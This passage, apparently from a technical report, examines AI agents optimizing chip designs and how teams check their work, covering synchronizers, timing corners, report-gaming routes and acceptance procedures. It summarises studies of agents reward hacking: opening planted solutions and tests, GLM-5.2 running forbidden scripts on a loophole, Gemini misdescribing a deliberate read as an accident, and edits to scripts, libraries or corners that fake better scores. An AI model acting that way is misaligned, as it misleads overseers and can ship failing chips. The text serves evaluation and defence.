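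A simulation in which the clock runs from the start would not reproduce this, and the hardware tests missed it too. NASA's *WIRE Case Study* (2013) explains that the test box mostly checked that the devices received current when they should fire, and did little to check that they stayed off otherwise. An agent that converts resets to a type that uses less area or power, or removes them from registers that supposedly always receive a value before they are used, needs a test that starts from arbitrary register contents and, where it matters, without a clock.

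Leaving out a reset can be correct, for instance on a data register that the circuit ignores until a separate valid bit is set. It can even be an improvement in synchronizer flip-flops, where *Eleven Ways to Boost Your Synchronizer* (Beer and Ginosar, 2014) advises against both reset and scan.

Scan is the standard manufacturing-test circuit. It links a chip's flip-flops into long chains, so the factory can shift in test values, run the logic for a cycle and shift out the results. Each flip-flop needs a selector at its input, which adds area and delay. Without scan, many defects would be almost impossible to detect from the chip's pins. Tools usually insert the chains during synthesis, so an agent that edits only RTL is unlikely to delete them, but one that controls the synthesis script could leave them out. Scan is also a security risk, because an attacker could use it to read or inject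 register values. OpenTitan's *Reset vs. Non-Reset Flops* concludes that the chip must protect entry to and exit from scan mode in any case, so taking sensitive registers off the chain brings no benefit.

### The 2025 study of timing logic

To leave synchronizers alone, a model has to understand what they are for. Xu, Li and Wang (2025) tested something close to this in *Rethinking LLM-Based RTL Code Optimization Via Timing Logic Metamorphosis*. They collected 153 pieces of RTL, including 40 on state machines and other control over several cycles, and 32 on clock domains. They then rewrote each one into a more complicated version with the same behaviour, for example by adding states that do nothing. A good optimizer should reduce both versions to the same circuit.

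On plain logic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RTLRewriter removed all the added complexity, while Yosys left more than three times as many cells. The table shows results for the complicated versions of the two harder groups, relative to Yosys's results for the originals. Lower values are better.

| Optimizer | State machines, area | State machines, delay | Clock domains, area | Clock domains, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
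| GPT-4 | 7.93 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| RTLRewriter | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Yosys | 2.93 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.07 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that language models do no better than conventional tools on complex timing logic because the models reason poorly about time. This conclusion fits the results for GPT-4, which split the state machines with extra registers instead of merging the redundant states. Its designs gained some speed but took up almost eight times the area. The conclusion fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet less well, because that model did at least slightly better than Yosys in all four columns. Both models are also long out of date.

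For the clock-domain test, Xu and colleagues created the complicated versions by splitting a circuit between two clocks and inserting synchronizers. One clock runs at the same frequency as the other or a fixed multiple of it, so the synchronizers are unnecessary and deleting them gives the best result. The paper even suggests telling the model to merge the clock domains. If the clocks came from two independent oscillators, the same edit would produce the failures calculated above. The RTL may look the same in both cases, because the relationship between the clocks is normally specified in the constraint file, and the study's prompt contained only a short instruction and the RTL. The study therefore measures how well models simplify timing logic, but not whether they would keep a synchronizer that the chip needs.

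### What AI agents have lost so far

In the trial by Bhadra, Claude Opus 4.8 gave up 1.555 nanoseconds of slack when it shrank a filter, which is the clearest documented loss of margin. The task rewarded only area, and the evaluation could not penalize the lost slack. The slack was presumably spare, since the filter would have scored zero if it had missed its clock target. However, the benchmark analyses timing at a single typical corner and before layout, where spare margin matters most.

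Models also seem to leave out protection that the prompt doesn't ask for. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models functional specifications for 98 designs from real chips, each in four languages. A typical unstated requirement was to erase a secret from a buffer after use, including after an error. The models passed the functional tests 73% to 79% of the time and the security tests 14% to 35%. When the prompt named the relevant type of weakness, the security rate rose to between 56% and 64%, but the functional rate fell to about the same range.

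So the models could often write the protection once they knew it was needed. They ran without extended reasoning, which may have lowered all the scores. Real projects create the same gap by recording protections outside the functional description. Yang and colleagues counted 283 countermeasures in OpenTitan's blocks, all listed in a separate configuration file. An agent that reads only the description could easily mistake an existing countermeasure for unnecessary circuitry. But this study looked at whether models leave protections out of new code, not whether they remove them from old code to save area.

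Models have also failed to notice missing protection. *ViTAD* (2025), which describes a system that repairs timing violations, reports a case in which an interrupt signal went straight from a processor's clock domain to a debugging unit's. The model had the violating path and relevant background knowledge but did not identify the missing synchronizer as the cause. Newer models can do better. In Bhadra's trial, two Claude models made a queue safe between two clocks.

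None of these studies reports an agent that deleted a working synchronizer, an error-correcting code or triplicated logic to improve its score, so this remains a prediction. It seems likely to be observed eventually, because conventional tools do it by default and a PPA score rewards it, but benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting it. TicTacBench's circuits have at most one clock, and *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026) also leaves out designs with several clocks.

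### When trimming margin is good engineering

Margin takes up area and power on every chip, and engineers often add more than they need because each team adds its own margin for the same uncertainty. In the earlier example of a path with 16 cells, a statistical calculation freed 180 of the 240 picoseconds reserved for variation. *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025) recommends roughly this order of work: close timing at the corners with a suitable guard band, then use statistical timing analysis for the final sign-off.

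Synchronizers can also have too much margin. Suppose a company sells a million chips with 1,000 synchronizers each and will accept one failure in 1,000 years across all of them. Each synchronizer then needs an MTBF of 10¹² years. With Ginosar's figures for the 28-nanometre process, that takes about 0.6 nanoseconds of settling time. An agent would be right to use the remaining 0.4 nanoseconds of the cycle for wire delay.

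But Ginosar warns that manufacturing variation can make τ several times larger than simulations predict. If τ were 20 picoseconds instead of 10, each of those synchronizers would fail about every 46 days.

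## Other ways to improve a report, and what agents have been seen to do

Area, timing and power figures depend not only on the circuit but also on library files, tool scripts and the program that reads the report. An agent that can edit these files can improve the figures without changing the RTL or the timing constraints. Some of these edits are routine engineering, and others are accidental.

| Change | What the report shows | Trace |
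|---|---|---|
| Easier corner | More slack, though the circuit may be too slow at the required corner | The library's name in the tool log |
| Edited library file | Smaller or faster cells | A checksum that differs from the original file's |
| Altered tool script | Only the paths or checks that pass | A different result from the original script |
| Block marked as empty | Less area and power, and no slow paths inside the block | A warning in the synthesis log |
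| Stale report | The last successful result | A report older than the RTL |
| Failed runs dropped from an average | A higher average | Fewer results than designs |
| Missing value read as zero | No violation, or no delay at all | An empty field in the tool's own output |
| Readable answer file | A good result that the agent may have copied | A log of file access |

### Easier conditions and missing blocks

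The failing path in the earlier timing examples has a slack of −0.08 nanoseconds. Suppose that figure comes from the slow corner, and that delays and setup time are 30% shorter at the typical corner. The signal then arrives at 0.69 nanoseconds instead of 0.98, and the slack becomes about +0.23. If no other path is slower, the effective clock period falls from 1.08 to 0.77 nanoseconds, even though the circuit is the same.

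A typical-corner figure is fine if it is labeled as one. Verkor gave one for its encryption circuit, and Bhadra's GateTruth benchmark uses the typical corner throughout. The figure is misleading when a reader compares it with a slow-corner target, or when an agent switches corners between the "before" and "after" measurements.

It is also normal to mark a block as empty, or as a "black box", as engineers do for memories that come from a separate generator. But suppose an agent's synthesis script does this to a multiplier that takes up 3,000 of a design's 10,000 square micrometres. The reported area falls by 30%, and timing paths stop at the edge of the multiplier, so a slow multiplication no longer appears as a violation. The functional tests still pass because the simulator reads the full RTL. Yosys warns that it does not know the block's area, but a program that extracts only the total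 would miss the warning.

Altered scripts can be harder to spot because every number in the report may be correct. For example, a timing script that reports only paths between registers leaves out any violation at the block's outputs.

A readable answer file causes a different problem. The resulting circuit may be good, but the evaluation no longer measures whether the agent could have designed it without the file.

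### Faults that nobody intended

A stale report usually comes from a failed run. An agent makes an edit that synthesis cannot process, the tool stops, and the previous run's report stays in the folder. If the scoring program does not check the tool's exit status or the file's date, it gives the broken design the score of the last working one.

Averages can be similarly misleading when they leave out failed designs. Suppose an agent reduces the area of seven designs by 20% each and breaks three others. The average saving is 20% if the three failures are left out, and 14% if they count as no saving.

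Leaving out some runs can be reasonable if the study discloses it. *HWRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can understand hardware they did not design, reports runs stopped by a safety filter, a crash or a sandbox fault separately instead of counting them as failures. In NVIDIA's HORIZON study, Yu and colleagues report 100% average coverage for one test-writing category and disclose that seven of its 67 designs had no readable coverage data. Counting those seven as zero would lower the average to about 90%.

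Reading a missing value as zero is most dangerous when zero is a good result. In TicTacBench, Wang and colleagues give any design that meets timing a WNS of exactly zero, so a parser that turned an empty field into zero would count a failed analysis as a success. They do not report such a fault, but *Alpha-RTL* reports delays of zero for a few of its designs.

An automated search makes these faults worse. Suppose one synthesis run in 500 returns an empty delay, which the parser reads as zero. An engineer who runs synthesis ten times probably won't see the fault. A system that runs it 3,000 times will encounter the fault about six times, and any of those results would beat every real circuit on delay. The system would keep a faulty result as its best design, even if the agent had made only honest edits.

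Bhadra reports that an outside review found a fault of this kind in GateTruth's own software. If the folder of hidden tests was missing, every faulty design failed with the same setup error, and the program counted each error as a fault caught by the tests. For one circuit it reported a perfect score of 11 out of 11 without running any hidden tests. The corrected program first checks that the unmodified design passes.

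GateTruth's agent trial had a similar problem with its token budgets, which agents exceeded in 31 of the 56 runs. GPT-5's only successful run used 155,657 tokens against a limit of 150,000, but the software recorded no overrun. Bhadra traced this to faulty budget checks rather than to the agents.

### What hardware studies have found

The most direct evidence on whether agents cheat comes from a benchmark for repairing bugs. In *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial coding agents on 511 problems from public hardware projects. They then searched the 749 successful repairs for signs of cheating, such as edits to the checker, deleted assertions and expected values written directly into the code, and found no confirmed case.

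With no cases in 749, the true rate could still be as high as 0.40%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. That figure does not account for the limits of the audit's design. Zou and colleagues kept the checker and the scripts that run it outside the folder the agents could edit, so the easiest ways to cheat were unavailable. They also looked only for particular signs of cheating. The agents' task was to fix bugs, and agents that have to reach a numerical target for area, timing or power might behave differently.

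GateTruth's trial did have such targets, and the closest thing to an incident happened there. The agents were supposed to read only the design folder, but the software did not enforce this. Bhadra checked the records of all 56 runs and found five cases in which an agent had opened a task's public testbench, three by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two by GPT-5.

Neither model saw the hidden tests that decided the score, because they were not in the sandbox. The models solved two of the four tasks involved, and Bhadra found no evidence that reading the testbench helped but could not rule it out. The reads are also weak evidence of cheating, because the agents had to guess file names and may have been looking for information about the task.

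The agents could overwrite only the design file, so the trial could not show whether they would have changed a corner, a script or a library given access.

Most of the other hardware papers describe defences and report no incidents. Zhou and colleagues designed CLOSER-Bench to rebuild each design with untouched scripts and to test it at corners the agent has not seen. Wang and colleagues also repeat the whole layout in a clean environment. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) passes only the finished circuit to a separate grader and hides the grading results from the agent. Yu and colleagues note that RTL benchmarks generally cannot detect reward hacking.

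None of these papers documents an agent deliberately changing a measurement to improve its PPA or timing score. This is only weak evidence that agents rarely do so, because the one systematic search among the papers, Zou and colleagues' audit, covered a different kind of task.

### Planted shortcuts in software tasks

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of other kinds of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, some of which exploited a badly specified goal. These accounts show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often.

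Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how often agents take a shortcut by planting one. To each of 89 software tasks from an existing benchmark, they added a folder called "admin" that contained the correct solution and the tests. Monitoring software recorded every time an agent opened these files, so nobody had to judge from a transcript whether the agent had taken the shortcut.

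They ran five agents on every task with five versions of the instructions. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid information leaks | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read "admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
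| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Overall, agents opened the files in 359 of 2,183 runs (16.4%). A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, and a specific ban brought it close to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the general warning than without one, and still opened them in 16.3% of runs when told not to read the folder. Agents also opened the files more often on harder tasks.

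Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on reward hacking because the monitor detects only the planted shortcuts. However, some of the recorded cases may not have been cheating. A note in the folder described the files as reference solutions and tests but did not forbid reading them, so in the runs without a warning, an agent that explored its working folder broke no explicit rule.

The rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. Four of these models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification, but on at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. Applying 16.4%, or any of the other figures, to chip design would be a mistake.

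### HackBench's natural and injected cases

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do machine-learning research, which resembles PPA optimization in that an agent repeatedly edits code to improve a number. In preliminary experiments, the agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. When they did cheat, they did so in only a few ways, such as making up results or reporting only the most favourable random seeds.

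This left too few examples for HackBench, their benchmark for detecting such behaviour, so they combined 41 records of agents that had cheated on their own with 128 into which they had injected a hack. A language model made each injected record by inserting the cheating commands into a real run and then changing the later outputs to match. HackBench therefore measures how well a monitor can find hacks, but not how often agents commit them.

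Several of its categories have close counterparts in chip design. In one example, an agent edited a grader to keep only the result from the best random seed instead of the average. Layout tools can give different results for different seeds, and choosing the best layout is legitimate if the team will manufacture that one, but misleading if the team is comparing two design methods and only one of them gets 20 attempts. In another example, an agent replaced the required evaluation model with a smaller one, much as an agent designing a chip might substitute an easier cell library.

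The records have a median of 264 commands, and typically only one is part of a hack. Claude Opus 5 did best of the eight models that tried to find the exact commands, with an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. Another model reviewing an agent's log can therefore miss a single changed line in a synthesis script.

Together, the two studies suggest that a precise instruction, such as "do not change the library, the corner or the report scripts", will probably work better than a general request not to cheat. Neither study tested this on hardware.

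### Error, misunderstanding or intent

Suppose an agent adds a false-path exception between two clocks that actually come from the same source. The violation disappears from the report, and the chip may fail. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The agent made an honest error and believed that the clocks were unrelated.
- It misunderstood the task and thought that any edit that produced a clean report was acceptable.
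- It knew that the deadline was real and removed it to raise its score.

The constraint file is identical in all three cases, so evidence about the reason for the edit has to come from elsewhere, such as what the agent did beforehand. If the agent traced both clocks back to their sources and misread the result, the edit was probably an error. If it read only the list of violations, error is a less likely explanation, although the agent could also have been careless.

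The scope of the exception is also evidence of whether the agent thought the clocks were unrelated. If it did, it should have exempted every path between them, including those that already met their timing, so an exception for just the 12 failing paths would be suspicious.

The agent's own account of the change is useful, especially if it wrote the account before seeing the new slack. In one of Roth and colleagues' runs without a warning, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests, and it offered to redo the task without them. That looks more like a misunderstanding of what was allowed than an attempt to deceive. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but it knowingly looked for a way around the rule and ran the scripts in the folder, reasoning that "the instruction says don't read content, not don't run".

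An agent's account of its work can also be incomplete or self-serving. Gemini 3.1 Pro, told not to open tests, described reading one as an accident and then deliberately used a value from it. Reviewers therefore need to compare what an agent writes with the log of what it did.

Repeating the task with different instructions can separate the explanations further. A team could add a statement that both clocks share a source in one version, and a rule that exceptions must describe the real circuit in another. If the statement stops the false exceptions, the agent probably lacked information. If only the rule stops them, the agent probably misunderstood what was allowed, or knew and complied only when told. If neither stops them, that would be much stronger evidence of intent. A single run of each version would not be enough, because the same model can behave differently each time.

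## How to check a design against all its targets

To decide whether to accept an agent's design, a team has to measure the design again under conditions the agent could not change, and compare every result with the specification. This takes several checks, because each one misses faults that another would catch. The team can do this without knowing why the agent made a particular edit.

### The acceptance procedure

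| Step | What the team does | Faults it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean rebuild | Runs synthesis and layout on the agent's files with the original scripts and libraries | Stale reports, altered scripts, swapped libraries |
| 2. Hidden functional tests | Simulates the RTL with tests the agent has not seen | RTL tailored to the visible tests |
| 3. Equivalence check | Compares the new RTL with the old RTL, and the netlist with the new RTL | Deleted functions, synthesis mistakes |
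| 4. Gate-level simulation | Simulates the netlist with delays from the layout | Faulty reset or power-up, invalid timing exceptions |
| 5. Timing at several corners | Calculates setup and hold slack from the finished layout | Paths that are too slow or too fast, lost margin |
| 6. Search for unconstrained paths | Lists registers without a clock and paths without a deadline | Violations missing from the timing report |
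| 7. Power under a stated workload | Runs the same recorded task on the old and new designs | Savings that come from idle time or default activity |
| 8. Layout checks | Checks the shapes, the connections and the supply voltage | Layouts that the factory cannot make, broken wires |

The rebuild comes first because the later steps use the netlist and layout it produces. The team should copy over only the files that the specification lets the agent edit. Some tool settings affect the circuit, and others control the checks. For example, LibreLane's *Built-in Steps and their Configuration Variables* documents a setting that determines whether the flow stops if a pin is disconnected after routing, and an agent trying to get a run to finish could turn it off. So the rebuild can use the agent's packing density, but it should use the team's error settings.

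Hidden tests also need to be checked. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild circuits that they can run but not inspect, includes broken netlists that its tests must reject. A design gets no credit for area, delay or power until it passes every hidden test.

The agent that wrote a design should not be the only one to write its tests. Zhou and colleagues had three agents repair and test the same circuit, a converter between data buses of different widths. All three repaired two faults in the circuit in both attempts. Each also wrote a testbench. The testbench from an agent using GPT-5.6 caught all 17 hidden faults, another caught one fault, and the third rejected the correct design. With only one testbench per agent, these results can't be used to rank the models, but an agent that can repair a circuit may still be unable to test it.

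Gate-level simulation exposes timing faults only if the simulator applies the delays from the layout. According to LibreLane, Verilator cannot read delay files, and Icarus Verilog, another free simulator, has only limited support for them.

The search for unconstrained paths can include a count of constrained endpoints. If an agent removed ten flip-flops but the count fell by 60, about 50 other endpoints are no longer constrained. An invalid two-cycle exception would not change the count, so each new exception also needs a proof or a review.

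Silicon Sprint AUC's *Module 4*, a guide to sign-off with free tools, describes a flow that checks the layout in several ways. Two programs, Magic and KLayout, each write the layout file, and the flow compares the two files to find any shape that appears in only one. Both programs also check the layout against the factory's rules. Other steps report voltage loss in the supply wiring and compare the layout's connections with the netlist.

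Comparing the layout with the netlist is especially important when an agent edits the layout directly, because the agent could remove a spacing violation by deleting one of the wires. Liu and colleagues asked agents to repair such violations and at first scored only whether the violations disappeared. They later compared the connections before and after 648 successful repairs by three models and found that none had changed the circuit. The strictest version of their check flagged 116 edits that broke the circuit, all in runs that had already failed.

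A design could pass all eight steps even if it has lost a synchronizer or an error-correcting code. Chips that rely on such parts also need the checks described earlier, such as running a clock-domain-crossing checker and injecting faults.

### How CLOSER-Bench combines the checks

CLOSER-Bench, which Zhou and colleagues presented in July 2026, combines most of this procedure into one score. It sets three tasks for the same design: writing RTL from a specification, turning correct but physically weak RTL into a layout, and producing a layout from the specification. Comparing the results is meant to show whether agents that can do the first two tasks separately can also do the third, where a timing failure after routing may require a change to the RTL.

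The score starts with seven checks, each of which gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

G = function × equivalence × gate-level simulation × timing × routing × layout rules × layout connections

A check that does not apply to a task counts as 1. Since the results are multiplied, one failure makes G zero. Each physical measure then receives a penalty if it misses its target:

penalty = max(0, ln(measured value / target))

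score = G × exp(−sum of weight × penalty)

The measures can include the number of clock cycles, which the scoring formulas described earlier leave out. The examples below use area, delay and power with an assumed weight of one third each.

| Design | Score |
|---|---|
| Meets all three targets and passes every check | 1.00 |
| 20% too large, otherwise meets its targets | 0.94 |
| A tenth of the target area, but double the target delay and power | 0.63 |
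| Half of every target, but fails the equivalence check | 0 |

GateTruth scores the design with a tenth of the area, Bhadra's lopsided example, above a design that is 20% better on every measure. If the reference values are the targets, CLOSER-Bench reverses the order because it gives no credit for beating a target, so a tiny area cannot make up for excessive delay and power.

The smooth penalty is useful during a search because the score rises as a design gets closer to its targets. It is less suitable for the final decision because a block that is 20% too large scores 0.94 but may not fit in the space reserved for it. A team with a fixed area or power limit should therefore add that limit to the pass-or-fail checks.

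### Public feedback and hidden conditions

While it works, a CLOSER-Bench agent can use a public set of tests and tools. The final evaluation rebuilds the design with untouched scripts and changes several conditions:

- the width of the data bus and the length of each transfer
- how often a neighbouring circuit makes the design wait
- the input numbers
- the corner
- the random seed for the floorplan, which sets the positions of the large blocks

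None of the hidden conditions appears in the public set, so a design that meets its timing only at the public corner, or only with one particular seed, would fail. Zhou and colleagues also plan to report the gap between public and hidden results. A large gap would suggest that an agent had fitted its design to the feedback.

Hidden test conditions are fair only if the specification covers them. For instance, CLOSER-Bench varies the bus width within the legal values. A test with a width that the specification excludes would reject good designs.

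The agents cannot edit the testbenches, reference models, tool scripts or prebuilt programs. The evaluation records whether an agent failed, ran out of time with a usable design, or stopped because the tools broke, so a server crash is not counted as a bad design.

Zhou and colleagues list Verilator as their simulator, so their gate-level simulation presumably compares function without realistic delays. It can show that the netlist behaves differently from the RTL, but it would not expose a false timing exception.

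Zhou and colleagues had not run the full comparison of agents when they published the benchmark. The benchmark's main design, a signal filter with a memory block, had reached only an early stage of routing, and its final checks were unfinished. The published results come from ten pilot tasks, many with only one valid trial, and Zhou and colleagues do not present these results as a ranking of models.

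### A speed target that was too easy

One pilot task asks the agent to speed up PicoRV32, a small open-source processor. A design receives the full score at 120 MHz. The benchmark's own solution reached 99.0 MHz, one agent reached 110.1 MHz, and OpenAI's Codex reached 181.7 MHz. Codex beat the target by 51% but received the same score it would have received at 120 MHz.

Whether a score should give credit for exceeding a target depends on the score's purpose. If a product needs a 120 MHz processor, a faster one may have no extra value and may use more power. But a benchmark that compares agents loses useful information when it treats 120 and 181.7 MHz as equal. Zhou and colleagues conclude that benchmark targets should be beyond what the best current agents can reach, and they always report the raw measurements alongside the score. A company accepting a real design should set the target by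 what the product needs.

### The cost of checking

Most of the computing time goes into layout. On a 96-core machine, Zhou and colleagues needed 18.3 minutes to take PicoRV32, with 27,590 cells, from RTL to a finished layout. Two stages, global placement and detailed routing, took 90% of that time. They propose three budgets for their linked tasks:

| Budget | Simulations | Synthesis or timing runs | Full layouts | Total time |
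|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 10 | 3 | 4 hours |
| Medium | 100 | 25 | 8 | 10 hours |
| High | No limit | 60 | 20 | 24 hours |

Twenty layouts of PicoRV32 would take about six hours. Since larger designs can need days or weeks, a practical compromise is to run the quick tests after every edit and the complete procedure only on a few promising versions.

Strict checks can also reject good designs. In GateTruth's RTL-writing tasks, 185 of 420 attempts failed, 99 of them because the code checker treated warnings as errors. Most of these warnings concerned mismatched bit widths, such as storing a nine-bit sum in an eight-bit signal. Bhadra defends the rule because such mismatches can be real faults and many companies forbid them. But Bhadra did not test the rejected designs with the warnings allowed, so some may have worked correctly.

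A clearer false alarm occurred in the audit by Liu and colleagues, where the strictest check rejected two of the 648 successful layout repairs because a connection between two metal layers had moved by 3 nanometres, even though all the electrical connections were still the same. Equivalence checks that reject retiming also raise false alarms.

It is better to state the permitted changes in advance, such as two extra cycles of latency, and choose a check that allows exactly those. Loosening every check would let real faults through. If a check runs out of time, the team should record the result as unknown and rerun it with a longer limit.

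### Locked files and an unenforced limit

Locking the constraint file stops an agent from deleting a timing constraint, but it also stops the agent from correcting a wrong one. GateTruth disqualifies any agent that changes the tests, formal properties, timing constraints or task description. Bhadra reasons that a legitimate optimization should never need to change them. This is true only if the locked files are correct, and benchmark files can be wrong, as with the RTLLM divider that fails its own testbench.

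LibreLane's separate constraint files for place and route and for sign-off can be used to avoid this problem. The agent could edit the place-and-route file, but the sign-off file would be locked, and the agent could only propose corrections to it, with evidence.

Restrictions on which files an agent can read also have to be enforced. Bhadra disclosed that agents in GateTruth's trial could open off-limits testbenches because the file-reading tool only kept them inside the sandbox, where the public testbenches were stored. The tool now accepts only files in the design folder, and Bhadra confirmed that it refuses the kind of request that had previously worked. The published results still come from the faulty version.

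Before the work starts, a team can test its access controls with a short script that tries to read the hidden tests, replace a cell library and edit the sign-off constraints. Every attempt should fail. The team should also save each submitted design with a checksum so that it can repeat the checks later. GateTruth's software now does this.

### Writing the specification

The checks can be only as precise as the specification. The table gives invented requirements for a small audio filter in the SKY130 process.

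| Item | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Run at 50 MHz | A 20 ns clock period after layout, with at least 0.2 ns of setup slack at the slow corner (1.60 V, 100 °C) and no hold violations at the fast corner (1.95 V, −40 °C) |
| Area | Keep it small | At most 40,000 µm² of cells after layout, including memories |
| Power | Use less power | At most 3 mW at the typical corner (1.80 V, 25 °C) during the supplied 100,000-cycle workload |
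| Latency | Do not slow it down | One result per cycle, at most two cycles later than in the original |
| Protection | Keep it reliable | Keep every synchronizer and the reset on every control register |
| Permitted edits | Do not cheat | Change only the RTL folder and the packing density, and leave the libraries, corners, report scripts and sign-off constraints alone |

Each physical requirement specifies a unit, a design stage and the measurement conditions, so that an agent cannot choose the stage or workload that gives the best figure.

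A request to improve one measure also needs to state the worst value the team will accept for each of the others. For area, delay and power, this is a maximum. Liu and colleagues set such limits in their tasks with several targets but not in those with one target, where an agent can succeed on clock speed however much power the circuit uses. A limit on the clock period could have ruled out the OpenROAD change that saved power but slowed the circuits down.

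The team should finish most of the specification before the agent starts optimizing. The *Signoff Checklist* from Open Se Cura, an open hardware project, calls for the specification to be about 90% complete, with all features defined, before a design enters its first main development stage. People can still add details and clarifications later, but each change should produce a new version, so that nobody checks a design against requirements the agent never received.

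### Reporting that a target cannot be met

Some targets are impossible to meet, and some tests are wrong. In the HORIZON study, for example, one ChipBench task had a specification that contradicted its tests. An agent facing either problem can keep trying, give up, or find a way to make the report look successful. A specification can give the agent another option by including instructions for reporting the problem.

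Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested this option on nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some tests rejected correct answers, and others contained wrong data. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each of four conditions, giving 360 runs per condition. Some runs included an escalation channel, a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority. Some included a written policy against editing the tests or writing expected answers into the code. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent did either.

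| | No reporting tool | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The tool and the policy worked best together. With both in place, six of the eight models stopped reward hacking completely, and two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. On its own, a brief warning in the prompt reduced the reward hacking rate only to 16.9%. The models solved 52.5% of problems with both measures, about the same as the 50.6% they solved with neither.

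The agents sent 154 reports, and 153 identified the real fault. Across all runs, including those with only the brief warning, a review of the agents' visible reasoning and code comments found concerns about the tests in 44% of cases, but only 12% of submitted answers mentioned any.

The tool may not account for the whole effect. Its instructions also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, and Gomez could not separate the effect of this advice from that of the tool. The definition of reward hacking was also strict. It included 70 runs in which an agent edited a test file but also submitted a correct solution.

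None of the nine problems involved hardware, and all of them had correct solutions. An impossible clock target is harder to recognize, because failing to find a fast enough circuit does not prove that none exists. A useful report from the agent would therefore include the best slack at each corner, the slowest path, the structures it tried and the requirement it would change. The team can then relax the target, correct a constraint or ask for another attempt. The design should not count as accepted just because the agent sent a report.

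### What people still approve

People also decide when to make exceptions to the checks. OpenTitan's *Ibex Processor Core Checklist* records a waiver for the clock-domain-crossing setup because no flow was available for a single block, so the check was left to whole-chip sign-off. The checklist also lists FPGA results as the basis for accepting the processor's timing. Both decisions may be reasonable at that stage, but neither is enough for manufacture. Later reviewers can use the written reasons to see what remains to be checked.

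In OpenTitan's *Hardware Development Stages*, a signed-off design is frozen at a version number and available for manufacture. If an agent edits the RTL afterwards, even to remove a single gate, the result is a new version that needs its own approval.

Commercial agents have similar limits. Synopsys rates its new agents at level 5, the top of its own autonomy scale, but told Tom's Hardware that people still set the guardrails and control the crucial approval checkpoints. Customers can choose where the agents must stop for inspection and remove stops as they gain confidence. At launch, more than 50 customer projects were under way, and Synopsys planned to make the agents generally available by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware found that no vendor had yet described when its agents stop retrying or hand a problem to an engineer.
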